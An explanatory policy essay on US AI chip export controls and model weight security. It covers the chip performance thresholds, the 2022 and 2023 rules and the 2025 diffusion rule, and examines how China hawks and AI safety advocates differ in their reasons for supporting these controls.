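# Chip export controls and model weight security: how China hawks and AI safety advocates came to support both, and where they disagree

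## Chip controls, model weights and the two groups that want to protect them

US export controls on AI chips, which date from October 2022, require sellers to get a government licence before sending advanced processors to certain countries, especially China. Model weight security means preventing anyone from stealing or leaking the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up a model. Two groups have supported both policies. China hawks consider limiting China's military or technological power more important than trading with it. AI safety advocates worry mainly about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, through either misuse or loss of human control.

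China hawks and AI safety advocates often ask for the same policies, but the hawks want to keep the technology away from China, while the safety advocates want to keep the number of people who have it small. These aims lead to different answers when someone has to write the details of a rule, such as which countries it covers, whether renting a chip counts as buying one, and what would justify lifting the restriction.

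### Why chips and weights

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that trains and runs a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that compute is the input governments can most readily control. Data, algorithms and finished models are intangible, and any number of people can use copies of them at once. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make. A seller can refuse to hand them over, and an inspector can count them and work out what they are capable of. Training a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) often takes thousands of chips in a data centre whose heavy power use is hard to hide.

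The supply of AI chips is so concentrated that a rule binding a few firms can cover most of it. Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67%, according to *Beyond Chips*, a July 2026 analysis by the American Action Forum, a think tank. The market for chipmaking machines is also concentrated, with the United States, Europe and Japan creating 89% of its value.

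Model weights, the output of training, are the other control point. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities, and as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Someone who copies the weights gets the result of that investment. Developers cannot recall a stolen copy, so they have to protect weights before a theft. Their algorithmic insights are also worth stealing, but a later RAND report judges these harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed.

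Chip controls and model weight security depend on each other. A country that is short of chips has more to gain from stealing a model, since theft lets it skip the training run. But it still needs chips to run the model, and a great many to run it at scale, so the shortage still limits how widely it can use the stolen model.

Chip exports have been subject to licensing since 2022, but model weights no longer have their own export classification. The government created one in January 2025 as part of the diffusion rule, which set worldwide limits on AI exports. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally deleted the classification, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Protecting weights is therefore mainly up to the companies that hold them.

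### How an export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls. Its mission statement lists national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, along with American leadership in strategic technology. It does not mention accidents or loss of control, so safety advocates who support chip controls are relying on an agency with other goals. BIS also does not write every rule it issues. According to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that rule.

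Every controlled product has a classification number, which for advanced AI chips is 3A090. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number and the destination, and sometimes on the buyer and the intended use. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, BIS must take a first step within nine days of registering an application, such as approving it, giving notice that it intends to refuse, or referring it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense and State have the stronger interest in chips, because BIS controls them on grounds of "regional stability", which concerns both departments. If a department makes no recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection.

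If the departments disagree about a licence application, a committee chair decides. A department that dislikes the decision can appeal to a second committee, then to a board, both of which vote, and finally to the President. An objecting department cannot block a licence by itself. BIS has to resolve an application or send it to the President within 90 days, not counting time spent on certain steps, such as checking whether a buyer is genuine.

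Officials also follow a review policy that sets their starting point. Under a *presumption of denial*, they start from refusal, but the applicant can still win approval by overcoming that presumption. Under *case-by-case review*, they have no default answer and weigh the particular chip, buyer and use, and they may still refuse.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China. A presumption of denial discourages companies from applying, since few will prepare an application they expect to lose. For this reason, BIS predicted in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that the change would lead to about 100 more applications a year. It also set conditions, one of which caps a chip's total shipments to China at half the number that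 US customers have received.

BIS made that change without advance notice or public comment, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, and it took effect the day it was published. Because an administration can loosen or tighten chip policy this quickly, anyone who wants a control to outlast the current officials has to seek legislation from Congress.

### Measuring a chip

A rule about "advanced" chips needs a number, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

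TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, a step that neural networks repeat many times. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations. In practice, TPP is the speed on the datasheet times the number of bits in each input. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

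NVIDIA's listed speeds for the H200 have to be halved before the chip is checked against the export rules, because they assume sparsity, a shortcut for data full of zeros that the legal definition excludes. The shortcut requires at least two numbers in every group of four to be zero, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains, and it lets the chip run at up to twice its ordinary speed. The chip's datasheet (NVIDIA, 2023) lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with the footnote "With sparsity." Multiplying that figure by 8 gives 31,664, far above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set for case-by-case review. Halving the result gives 15,832, which is below the ceiling.

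| Input size | Listed speed (trillions per second) | Speed without sparsity | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 3,958 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| 16 bits | 1,979 | 989.5 | 15,832 |

The rows agree because the H200 runs half as fast when its inputs are twice as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. The H200's TPP is roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 TPP at which export controls apply to a data-centre chip of any size. (Controls can apply to smaller chips from 1,600 TPP if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.) The H200 is also well below the ceiling of 21,000 TPP. The January 2026 rule sets a second ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes a second on memory speed, and the H200's memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second.

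Where officials set the export limit matters a good deal. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the total processing performance of the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States with that of the best one Nvidia could export to restricted countries. The US chip's was 23.6 times as high under the 2025 rules and 3.54 times as high once the government agreed to H200 exports. Both figures assume that the controls work and that no other supplier steps in, and they leave out memory, which matters a lot for running large models.

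### The competition reasons

Competition-motivated supporters back a control because it keeps the United States ahead of China. David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official, made this case to a Senate committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) takes Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders and Ukraine's drone raid deep inside Russia as early signs of what AI-assisted precision will do in war. Voice data, biometric scans and location records also let a government track and coerce particular people, and he fears that Beijing will perfect such a system and export it. He also expects AI to drive economic growth.

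Feith focuses on chips because he thinks China is strong in most of what AI requires (engineers, energy, a government that can mobilise resources) but weak in compute. He cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a broadly similar forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

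People who share all these goals still disagree about how to use the advantage. Feith favours a denial strategy of keeping advanced chips from China so that its AI develops more slowly. The alternative is a dependence strategy of selling China enough American chips that it keeps relying on them and invests less in its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for BIS, came close to this when he defended the H200 decision in a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) press release. He said that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". His claim is about American industry, while the full dependence argument also includes the claim that China's chipmakers would grow more slowly if they had to compete with Nvidia.

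Feith denies this. He argues that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the chip controls, and that China came to lead or supply itself in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to push it. He thinks selling chips would only subsidise the effort. Del Sozzo and colleagues, by contrast, say that controls give the target a powerful incentive to find substitutes, and they point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the industrial revolution. The American Action Forum makes a milder claim, that Western controls during the Cold War delayed Soviet-bloc technology but did not stop it.

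Part of this dispute is about how long the contest will last. A delay is worth having if the next few years decide the outcome, even though China catches up later, but the protected home market that export controls give Chinese chipmakers looks like a serious drawback if the contest lasts for decades.

### The safety reasons

AI safety advocates have different reasons for their support. The simplest is that if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, each additional group able to build it adds another chance of one. The Substack essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes a similar argument and compares chip controls to efforts to keep other countries from obtaining nuclear weapons. It also concedes a gap in the reasoning, since people can agree that few groups should have the technology and still disagree about which ones. According to the essay, American researchers tend to assume the answer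 is the United States and its friends, and Chinese researchers have no reason to share that assumption.

The second reason is that slower AI progress would give researchers more time to make systems safe. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of compute policy. But a control that slows only China leads to more caution only if whoever is ahead uses the lead to work on safety.

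Chips also make AI development easier to verify. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. All of these depend on somebody knowing where the chips are. Sastry and colleagues differ on which measures would be desirable. They warn that such measures could reduce privacy and concentrate power, and that better algorithms could let developers do more with fewer chips.

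Finally, a government that withholds chips might use them as leverage for an agreement, offering to resume sales if a rival accepts limits and inspections. This works only if the government is willing to sell, which someone who wants to keep chips from the rival would see as giving away the advantage.

### What each set of reasons predicts

These reasons imply different preferences about rules. The table gives what somebody ought to want if that reason were the only one they had.

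| Issue | Competition, by denial | Competition, by dependence | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who faces limits | China, other adversaries and their firms abroad | China, and only for the very best chips | Anyone who could build a dangerous system, perhaps allies and American firms too |
| Chinese firms renting chips abroad | Forbid it | Allow it, on American chips | Possibly allow it, if the provider can watch and cut off the work |
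| Checks on a chip's location | Yes, to catch smugglers | Only if they do not put buyers off | Yes, and as groundwork for verifying agreements |
| Grounds for lifting controls | Very few while China remains a rival | A larger market for American chips | An agreement that inspectors can verify |
| Protecting weights | From China and other rival states | From China and other rival states | From every thief, with doubts about publishing powerful weights at all |

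The two groups disagree most clearly about renting computing power. Feith wants Congress to close off remote access, in which a customer rents computing power in a foreign data centre without taking delivery of the chips. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests stopping all chip sales to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work. This arrangement makes sense to someone worried about catastrophe, because the data centre's owner can cut a customer off. Someone worried about Chinese power would object that it gives China most of what the controls were meant to deny.

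Views on domestic regulation are another good way to tell the two groups apart. Feith sees no conflict between strict export controls and light regulation of American AI companies. Someone who supports export controls purely for safety reasons should find that combination odd, because a dangerous AI system is still dangerous if an American company builds it.

On many other questions, we would expect China hawks and AI safety advocates to take the same side, so the side someone takes reveals little about their reasons. For example, we would expect both to vote for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require safeguards against the diversion of chips to unauthorised users.

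### The trouble with motives

Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of what people want, but speakers fit them to the audience. A witness before a Senate committee, for example, has a strong incentive to talk about China. Feith also warned in his testimony that AI models will soon have alarming capabilities in biology, as they already do in hacking, a worry safety advocates share. He may hold it as firmly as his other concerns, but the testimony alone doesn't show how much it matters to him. Funding shows what a donor hopes to achieve, but the recipient may have held the same view before receiving the money. Votes are public and hard to reverse, but legislators vote on whole bills, which they support for several reasons at once.

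Many people hold both sets of reasons. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* distinguishes safety researchers from China hawks and protectionists, then takes a position between them, arguing that controls reduce the risk of extinction and, with luck, also hinder surveillance and repression. For people who hold both, it is more useful to ask which reason they put first when the two conflict than which group they belong to.

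Companies also have commercial reasons for the positions they take. Chipmakers lose sales when BIS refuses licences, which gives them a reason to find the dependence strategy convincing. AI developers buy the same chips and compete with Chinese models, so restrictions on China can leave them with more supply and weaker rivals. They also have a business reason to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable property. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had several OpenAI employees among its authors, although it states that it does not speak for their employers. A company's support for a control that helps its business is therefore weak evidence that it is concerned about either China or catastrophe, though its arguments may still be right. A position is stronger evidence when it goes against its holder's interests or preferences, as when a chipmaker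 endorses a limit on its own sales or a hawk accepts inspections of American data centres.

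## The October 2022 chip controls

The alliance formed around a rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022. Part of it had been public since 1 September, when news broke that the government was stopping Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the full rule a landmark in US-China relations. Sheehan (2022) wrote in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that it largely deprived China of the computing power it needs to train AI at scale. China hawks and AI safety advocates both had reasons to welcome this, and some critics have since argued that the safety advocates were behind the rule.

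### What the rule restricted

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of two tests. The first was met if the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more. According to the Federal Register, 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second are enough, as are 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The second was met if the chip could exchange data with other chips, excluding memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This rate matters because developers train large models on many chips, which have to keep passing results to one another.

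Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's best chips, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would have missed most of the trade. BIS therefore used a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US export law to a foreign-made chip if its maker relied on certain American software, technology or equipment. Officials would review license applications under a presumption of denial. BIS expected the new chip requirements to add about 1,600 applications a year.

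The rule covered much more than chips. Sellers needed a licence for covered parts going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that occupies no more than 41,600 cubic feet and delivers at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit. BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. BIS also restricted chipmaking tools, and Washington later pressed Japan and the Netherlands to do the same.

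BIS did not ask for public comments before issuing the controls. When companies complained, it said that it had consulted its technical advisory committees and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that the controls surprised Nvidia. So the company with the most to lose seems to have had little influence on the first rule, though it had much more on the later decisions to loosen controls.

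### What changed in October 2023

The link-speed test was the weak point. The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so a manufacturer could keep a chip fast and slow down its links, as Nvidia did with versions it made for China. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, manufacturers could also understate a chip's link speed, or sell it with a speed that the buyer could change afterwards. BIS had also underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips.

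The controls on chipmaking tools appeared to fall short in September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The processor was more advanced than the US threshold of 14 or 16 nanometres, since lower numbers mean more advanced manufacturing.

The revised chip rule came out the following month.

| | October 2022 | October 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
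| Speed | 4,800 or more (trillions of operations per second × bit length) | 4,800 TPP or more |
| Slower chips | Exempt | Covered from 1,600 TPP if performance per square millimetre is high enough |
| Link speed | Must also reach 600 gigabytes a second | No test |
| Destinations | China | China, Macau and a longer list of countries |
| Officials' starting point | Denial | Denial for China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo; approval for most buyers elsewhere |

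The speed threshold did not change, since TPP is a more precise version of the old calculation. Dropping the link test, a change the National Law Review also describes, extended the controls to the chips that Nvidia had adapted for China. The test for performance per square millimetre covered smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

The longer list of countries was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. The presumption of approval did not apply to buyers whose parent company was based in China, so a Chinese company couldn't count on buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted at the time that BIS also asked for comments on companies that use cloud services to develop AI models. BIS returned to that problem in a November 2026 rule.

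### The chokepoint argument

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the reasoning three weeks before the rule in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022). He said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies, as it had previously aimed to do. In advanced logic and memory chips, it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He argued that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as preserve a lead, citing the technology restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment.

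The October 2022 chip controls are a chokepoint policy, in which a country that controls something its rival needs and can't easily replace refuses to supply it. This invites the rival to do the same. Jake Sullivan, who had created a White House directorate for technology and national security, said after leaving office that officials had considered Chinese retaliation beforehand and kept the controls narrow to avoid provoking it (ChinaTalk, *Jake Sullivan*).

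WIRED's feature *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes how the policy reached the Commerce Department. Alan Estevez, who took charge of BIS in spring 2022, says he soon began hearing from White House officials and had breakfast with two of them, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny. He remembers the White House wanting to restrict more products than Commerce did. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the policy through. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, was less convinced and later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

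Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council. He now leads national security policy at Anthropic, an AI company with a stated focus on safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and had led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. People understandably suspect a safety motive because of these careers, but the careers don't show which arguments either man made for the controls.

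### Triolo's account

The technology analyst Paul Triolo thinks the controls had two sources. One was the chokepoint thinking of Sullivan, critics of China in Congress, and Washington think tanks. The other was compute governance, the idea of controlling AI development by controlling the hardware. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, he traces compute governance to early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report whose contributors included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

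These researchers were first concerned about the misuse of AI in general. Triolo says that around 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, which they saw as an authoritarian state that might misuse advanced AI or be the first to build AI with broadly human-level abilities. He considers this a mistake. He argues that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with few or no links to its military, and that a global safety regime is impossible without China.

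Triolo also says that former CSET staff brought the idea into government. They took jobs in the White House and the Commerce Department, where, by his account, they drove the work on export controls and heavily influenced Sullivan. CSET received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

The timing only partly supports the idea that safety research shaped the controls. Safety researchers were writing about compute well before 2022, but the detailed case by Sastry and colleagues appeared in 2024, more than a year after the rule. Influence ran in both directions, since the controls also gave researchers an example to study.

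### The charge against longtermists

Jacob Davis made a more pointed version of this argument in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and many of them are also effective altruists. Davis argued that public documents showed longtermists to be key players in the decision to impose the controls, which most commentators had attributed to protectionism and hostility to China. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he called the escalation of economic hostility toward China the most serious danger of effective altruism.

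A good deal of his evidence is a matter of record:

- **Funding.** Open Philanthropy supported the founding of CSET.
- **Staff.** Matheny went from CSET to a senior White House post on technology and national security. Saif Khan went from CSET to the National Security Council in April 2021.
- **Testimony.** Matheny urged a House committee in September 2020 to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Khan made the case for semiconductor controls to the Senate in March 2021, so that democracies would "lead in advanced chips".
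- **Published recommendations.** Carrick Flynn, who had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a CSET brief on export controls for AI in February 2020.

People with ties to AI safety publicly recommended semiconductor controls, and some of them held relevant jobs when the government later adopted such controls. Davis has to infer that they changed the outcome and that they did so because they feared an AI catastrophe. The second inference is weaker because Khan's remark about democracies, for example, is an argument about competition.

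Some of Davis's evidence is weak. He thought the rule's warnings about supercomputers, nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles could have come from a CSET paper. But BIS had blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centres over suspected nuclear weapons work in February 2015, four years before CSET existed. He also counted Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow, among the advocates. Wolf had been the assistant secretary in charge of export controls from 2010 to 2017, so he did not need longtermists to introduce him to the subject. Davis's critics made a similar objection about Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who they thought wanted America to build powerful AI before its rivals did.

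The policy also went further than some of the recommendations. Matheny had asked for equipment controls that allies would share, but BIS acted alone and restricted chips as well. A federal commission that Schmidt chaired and Matheny served on recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China, which is close to the standard Sullivan rejected as too modest.

Effective altruists disagree about what happened. One recalled that CSET in its early years had a reputation for opposing escalation. It published research showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than many in Washington believed, and people at CSET feared that exaggerated accounts would feed an arms race. The same person acknowledged that some of those researchers supported export controls, which appealed because they would set China back without speeding up American AI. Another replied that beating China in AI had been the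 central motivation in everything they had written about the controls. They had also heard that much of the policy world around Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but thought this only about as likely as not.

These are recollections and rumours, and they deserve less weight than the job histories and the testimony. They also conflict less than they seem to, since someone can believe that China is behind in AI, say so to calm people down, and still want to keep it behind. The research that eased fears about Chinese AI may even have made the chokepoint more attractive, because export controls can hurt a rival that depends on foreign chips.

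In ChinaTalk's 2025 retrospective *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, attributes changes in chip policy to technical understanding, not lobbying. A former official would probably prefer that explanation, but it fits the rule, because writing it required knowing that link speed matters for training and which number would separate an AI chip from an ordinary one. CSET had spent years on such questions. Its alumni probably had more influence on how the government restricted chips than on whether it wanted to, since Sullivan and others had their own reasons for wanting restrictions.

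### The reasons the government gave

The 2022 text in the Federal Register gives three main reasons for the controls: China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction, and its use of surveillance to abuse human rights. It describes AI as a means to these ends, for example in faster military decisions, autonomous weapons systems and the monitoring of citizens. It does not mention people losing control of an AI system or an accident with one.

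BIS gives AI models more attention in the 2023 text, explaining that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. One exchange in that Federal Register document comes closer to the safety advocates' concerns. A member of the public wrote that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world, and BIS replied, "BIS agrees." This is weak evidence of a safety motive, because the commenter was praising the rule for addressing military use and was worried about who would own the machines, a concern hawks share.

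The omission doesn't prove much by itself, since an agency justifies a rule with the reasons its law recognises. Sullivan's comments after leaving office are more informative. In 2025 he appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, so he had good reason to mention safety as a motive. He said the original aim had been to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could use for a national security advantage. He said generative AI changed officials' calculations afterwards, which fits the dates, since ChatGPT came out nearly eight weeks after the rule. He called existential questions "too imponderable at the moment", though he added that he took them seriously.

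The rule's design is also better explained by competition with China than by AI safety. BIS restricted China's access to chips but placed no requirements on American developers. A rule based on safety alone would more naturally have covered large training runs in any country. China hawks would have wanted this rule even without the safety concerns. Safety advocates could still support it because it left fewer developers able to train the most powerful models.

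## The 2025 diffusion rule and the Gulf data centre deals

The controls of October 2022 and October 2023 dealt mainly with China and its suppliers. They left open how many advanced chips the United States should sell to countries that are neither rivals nor its closest allies, such as India, Poland or the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Biden administration addressed this question on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked this "diffusion rule" among the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies.

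The diffusion rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, unless the buyer qualified for an exception, and it applied the same requirement to the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. It then agreed in outline to let the UAE buy far more chips than the rule would have allowed. The main dispute over both the rule and the UAE deal was among people who wanted to beat China. They disagreed about whether putting American chips in third countries would extend American power or give some of it away.

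### Three groups of countries

The top group was the United States and 18 allies: ten members of the European Union, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. A company based in one of these countries could buy advanced chips without a licence once it had certified how it would use them. It had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served American and allied interests.

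China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo made up the bottom group. The rules for them did not change, and officials kept the presumption of denial for export licence applications.

Every other country fell into the middle group, including NATO members such as Poland and Estonia. The rule classified companies by their parent's location as well as their own, so the French subsidiary of an Emirati company did not count as French.

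### The cap, counted in chips

For a middle-group country, officials would presume approval until its licensed imports reached 790 million TPP, a total meant to last from 2025 to 2027. After that they would refuse. Nvidia's H100 calculates as fast as the later H200, so it has the same TPP of 15,832, and the cap converts into chips like this:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* rounds this to 50,000. The same division works for the rule's other limits.

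| Limit | TPP | H100-class chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One authorised national operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

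Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could get its country's cap raised to as much as double by promising to protect the chips in line with US security interests.

The national cap applied only to buyers who went through ordinary licensing. A company that accepted American security conditions could get much more. By 2027 a single authorised operator could have held more than six times the national cap, and a country could have several such operators. BIS said it set the default low partly to push companies to accept the conditions.

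### Trusted operators and their obligations

Data centre companies could apply for two kinds of authorisation. A company based in the top group could get a universal one, which let it build anywhere except in the bottom group. Three limits came with it:

- no more than 25% of its AI computing power could be outside the top group;
- no more than 7% could be in any one country outside the top group;
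- an American company had to keep at least half in the United States.

An American cloud provider with a million H100-class chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India. These limits went well beyond preventing smuggling, because they would also have kept most of the industry on American or allied soil. Chips in an American-run data centre in Warsaw, for example, would have counted towards both the 25% limit for the group and the 7% limit for each country, even though they were unlikely to be smuggled to China.

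Companies from the middle group could also apply for the national authorisation, one country at a time, if their government had an arrangement with Washington. BIS set the quantities in the table to match the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to have needed about 12 months earlier.

Both kinds of operator had to pass a yearly outside audit against FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet anyone with unescorted access and turn away people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Twice a year, they had to report how many chips they had at each site. This requirement was close to the chip registry that Sastry and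 colleagues had discussed a year earlier as a tool for verifying AI development.

Operators also could not train a frontier model outside the top group, or rent computing power to companies from outside it for that purpose. They could still sell access to finished models. For example, a bank in Jakarta could have used the best American model through a data centre in Indonesia, but nobody could have trained that model there without permission.

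### A licence for model weights

The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule's weights provision as the first export control of its kind. The provision applied to closed models, whose weights are unpublished, if they were trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability because the two tend to rise together and developers set their compute budget before training starts.

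A middle-group country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a reasonable assumption given the delays in a large training run, the cluster would reach the threshold in about 58 days. The cap would still have kept the country behind the leaders as their clusters grew.

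Officials would by default refuse any application to send controlled weights to a company from the middle or bottom group. Companies based in the top group could store weights without a licence anywhere except the bottom group, if they met the security conditions. The control also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export law. BIS was this strict because a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

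Operators had to store weights on machines that no other organisation used. They also had to work out how fast each interface with access to the weights legitimately needed to send data, and block anything faster. If the permitted rate would still let a thief copy the weights within six months, only a narrow, well-defined interface could stay open. A thief would need about 63 kilobytes a second to copy one terabyte of weights in that time. Limits like this can work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

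BIS did not control published weights. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained above the threshold. It also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal it. As open models improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that a developer in a middle-group country who trained a model on American chips would have faced US controls on the model's weights, but could have avoided those controls by publishing the weights. This incentive to publish would seem strange to someone who wants to keep powerful models away from everyone who might misuse them.

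### Safety reasons in the rule's text

The 2022 chip rule did not mention accidents or loss of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closer to these concerns in its justification for the 2025 diffusion rule. It said that slowing the spread of chips and weights would, among other benefits, allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. Safety advocates make the same argument for delay. BIS also quoted a presidential memorandum warning that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked adequate protections.

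Most of the rule's text is about deliberate misuse by adversaries and terrorists, and about keeping American companies in the lead. BIS put no limits on what American developers could train at home, but it limited where they could put their computing power. The rule also covered friendly countries, which a rule aimed only at China would have had less reason to do. It seems to have been written by people who cared about both competition and AI safety, but more about competition.

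### Who backed it

The rule's most prominent supporters in Congress were China hawks. On 2 January 2025, before BIS published it, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to the commerce secretary that Chinese companies were getting American chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting them in foreign data centres, and that this required a global response. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025) records that both men supported the framework and wanted it to be stricter on companies tied to the Chinese Communist Party. In Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), Krishnamoorthi gave China's military modernisation and its persecution of the Uyghurs as his reasons. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said industry might not like the limits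 but that America should share its technology only with trusted partners.

From the safety-minded side, Anthropic supported the rule at length. In Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed two weeks before the compliance date, the company asked the Trump administration to keep the rule in force and tighten it. Its case had several steps:

- More computing power produces more capable models, and very powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or 2027.
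- The first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage.
- Export controls were already holding China back. Anthropic cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that American developers had been increasing their training compute fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese ones only threefold.
- Chinese buyers were getting round the controls through shell companies in third countries, so a control limited to China would leak.

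If Epoch's two rates held, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow by a factor of 1.67 each year and 4.6 over three years. That supports acting early, though Epoch rated some of its estimates for individual models as speculative.

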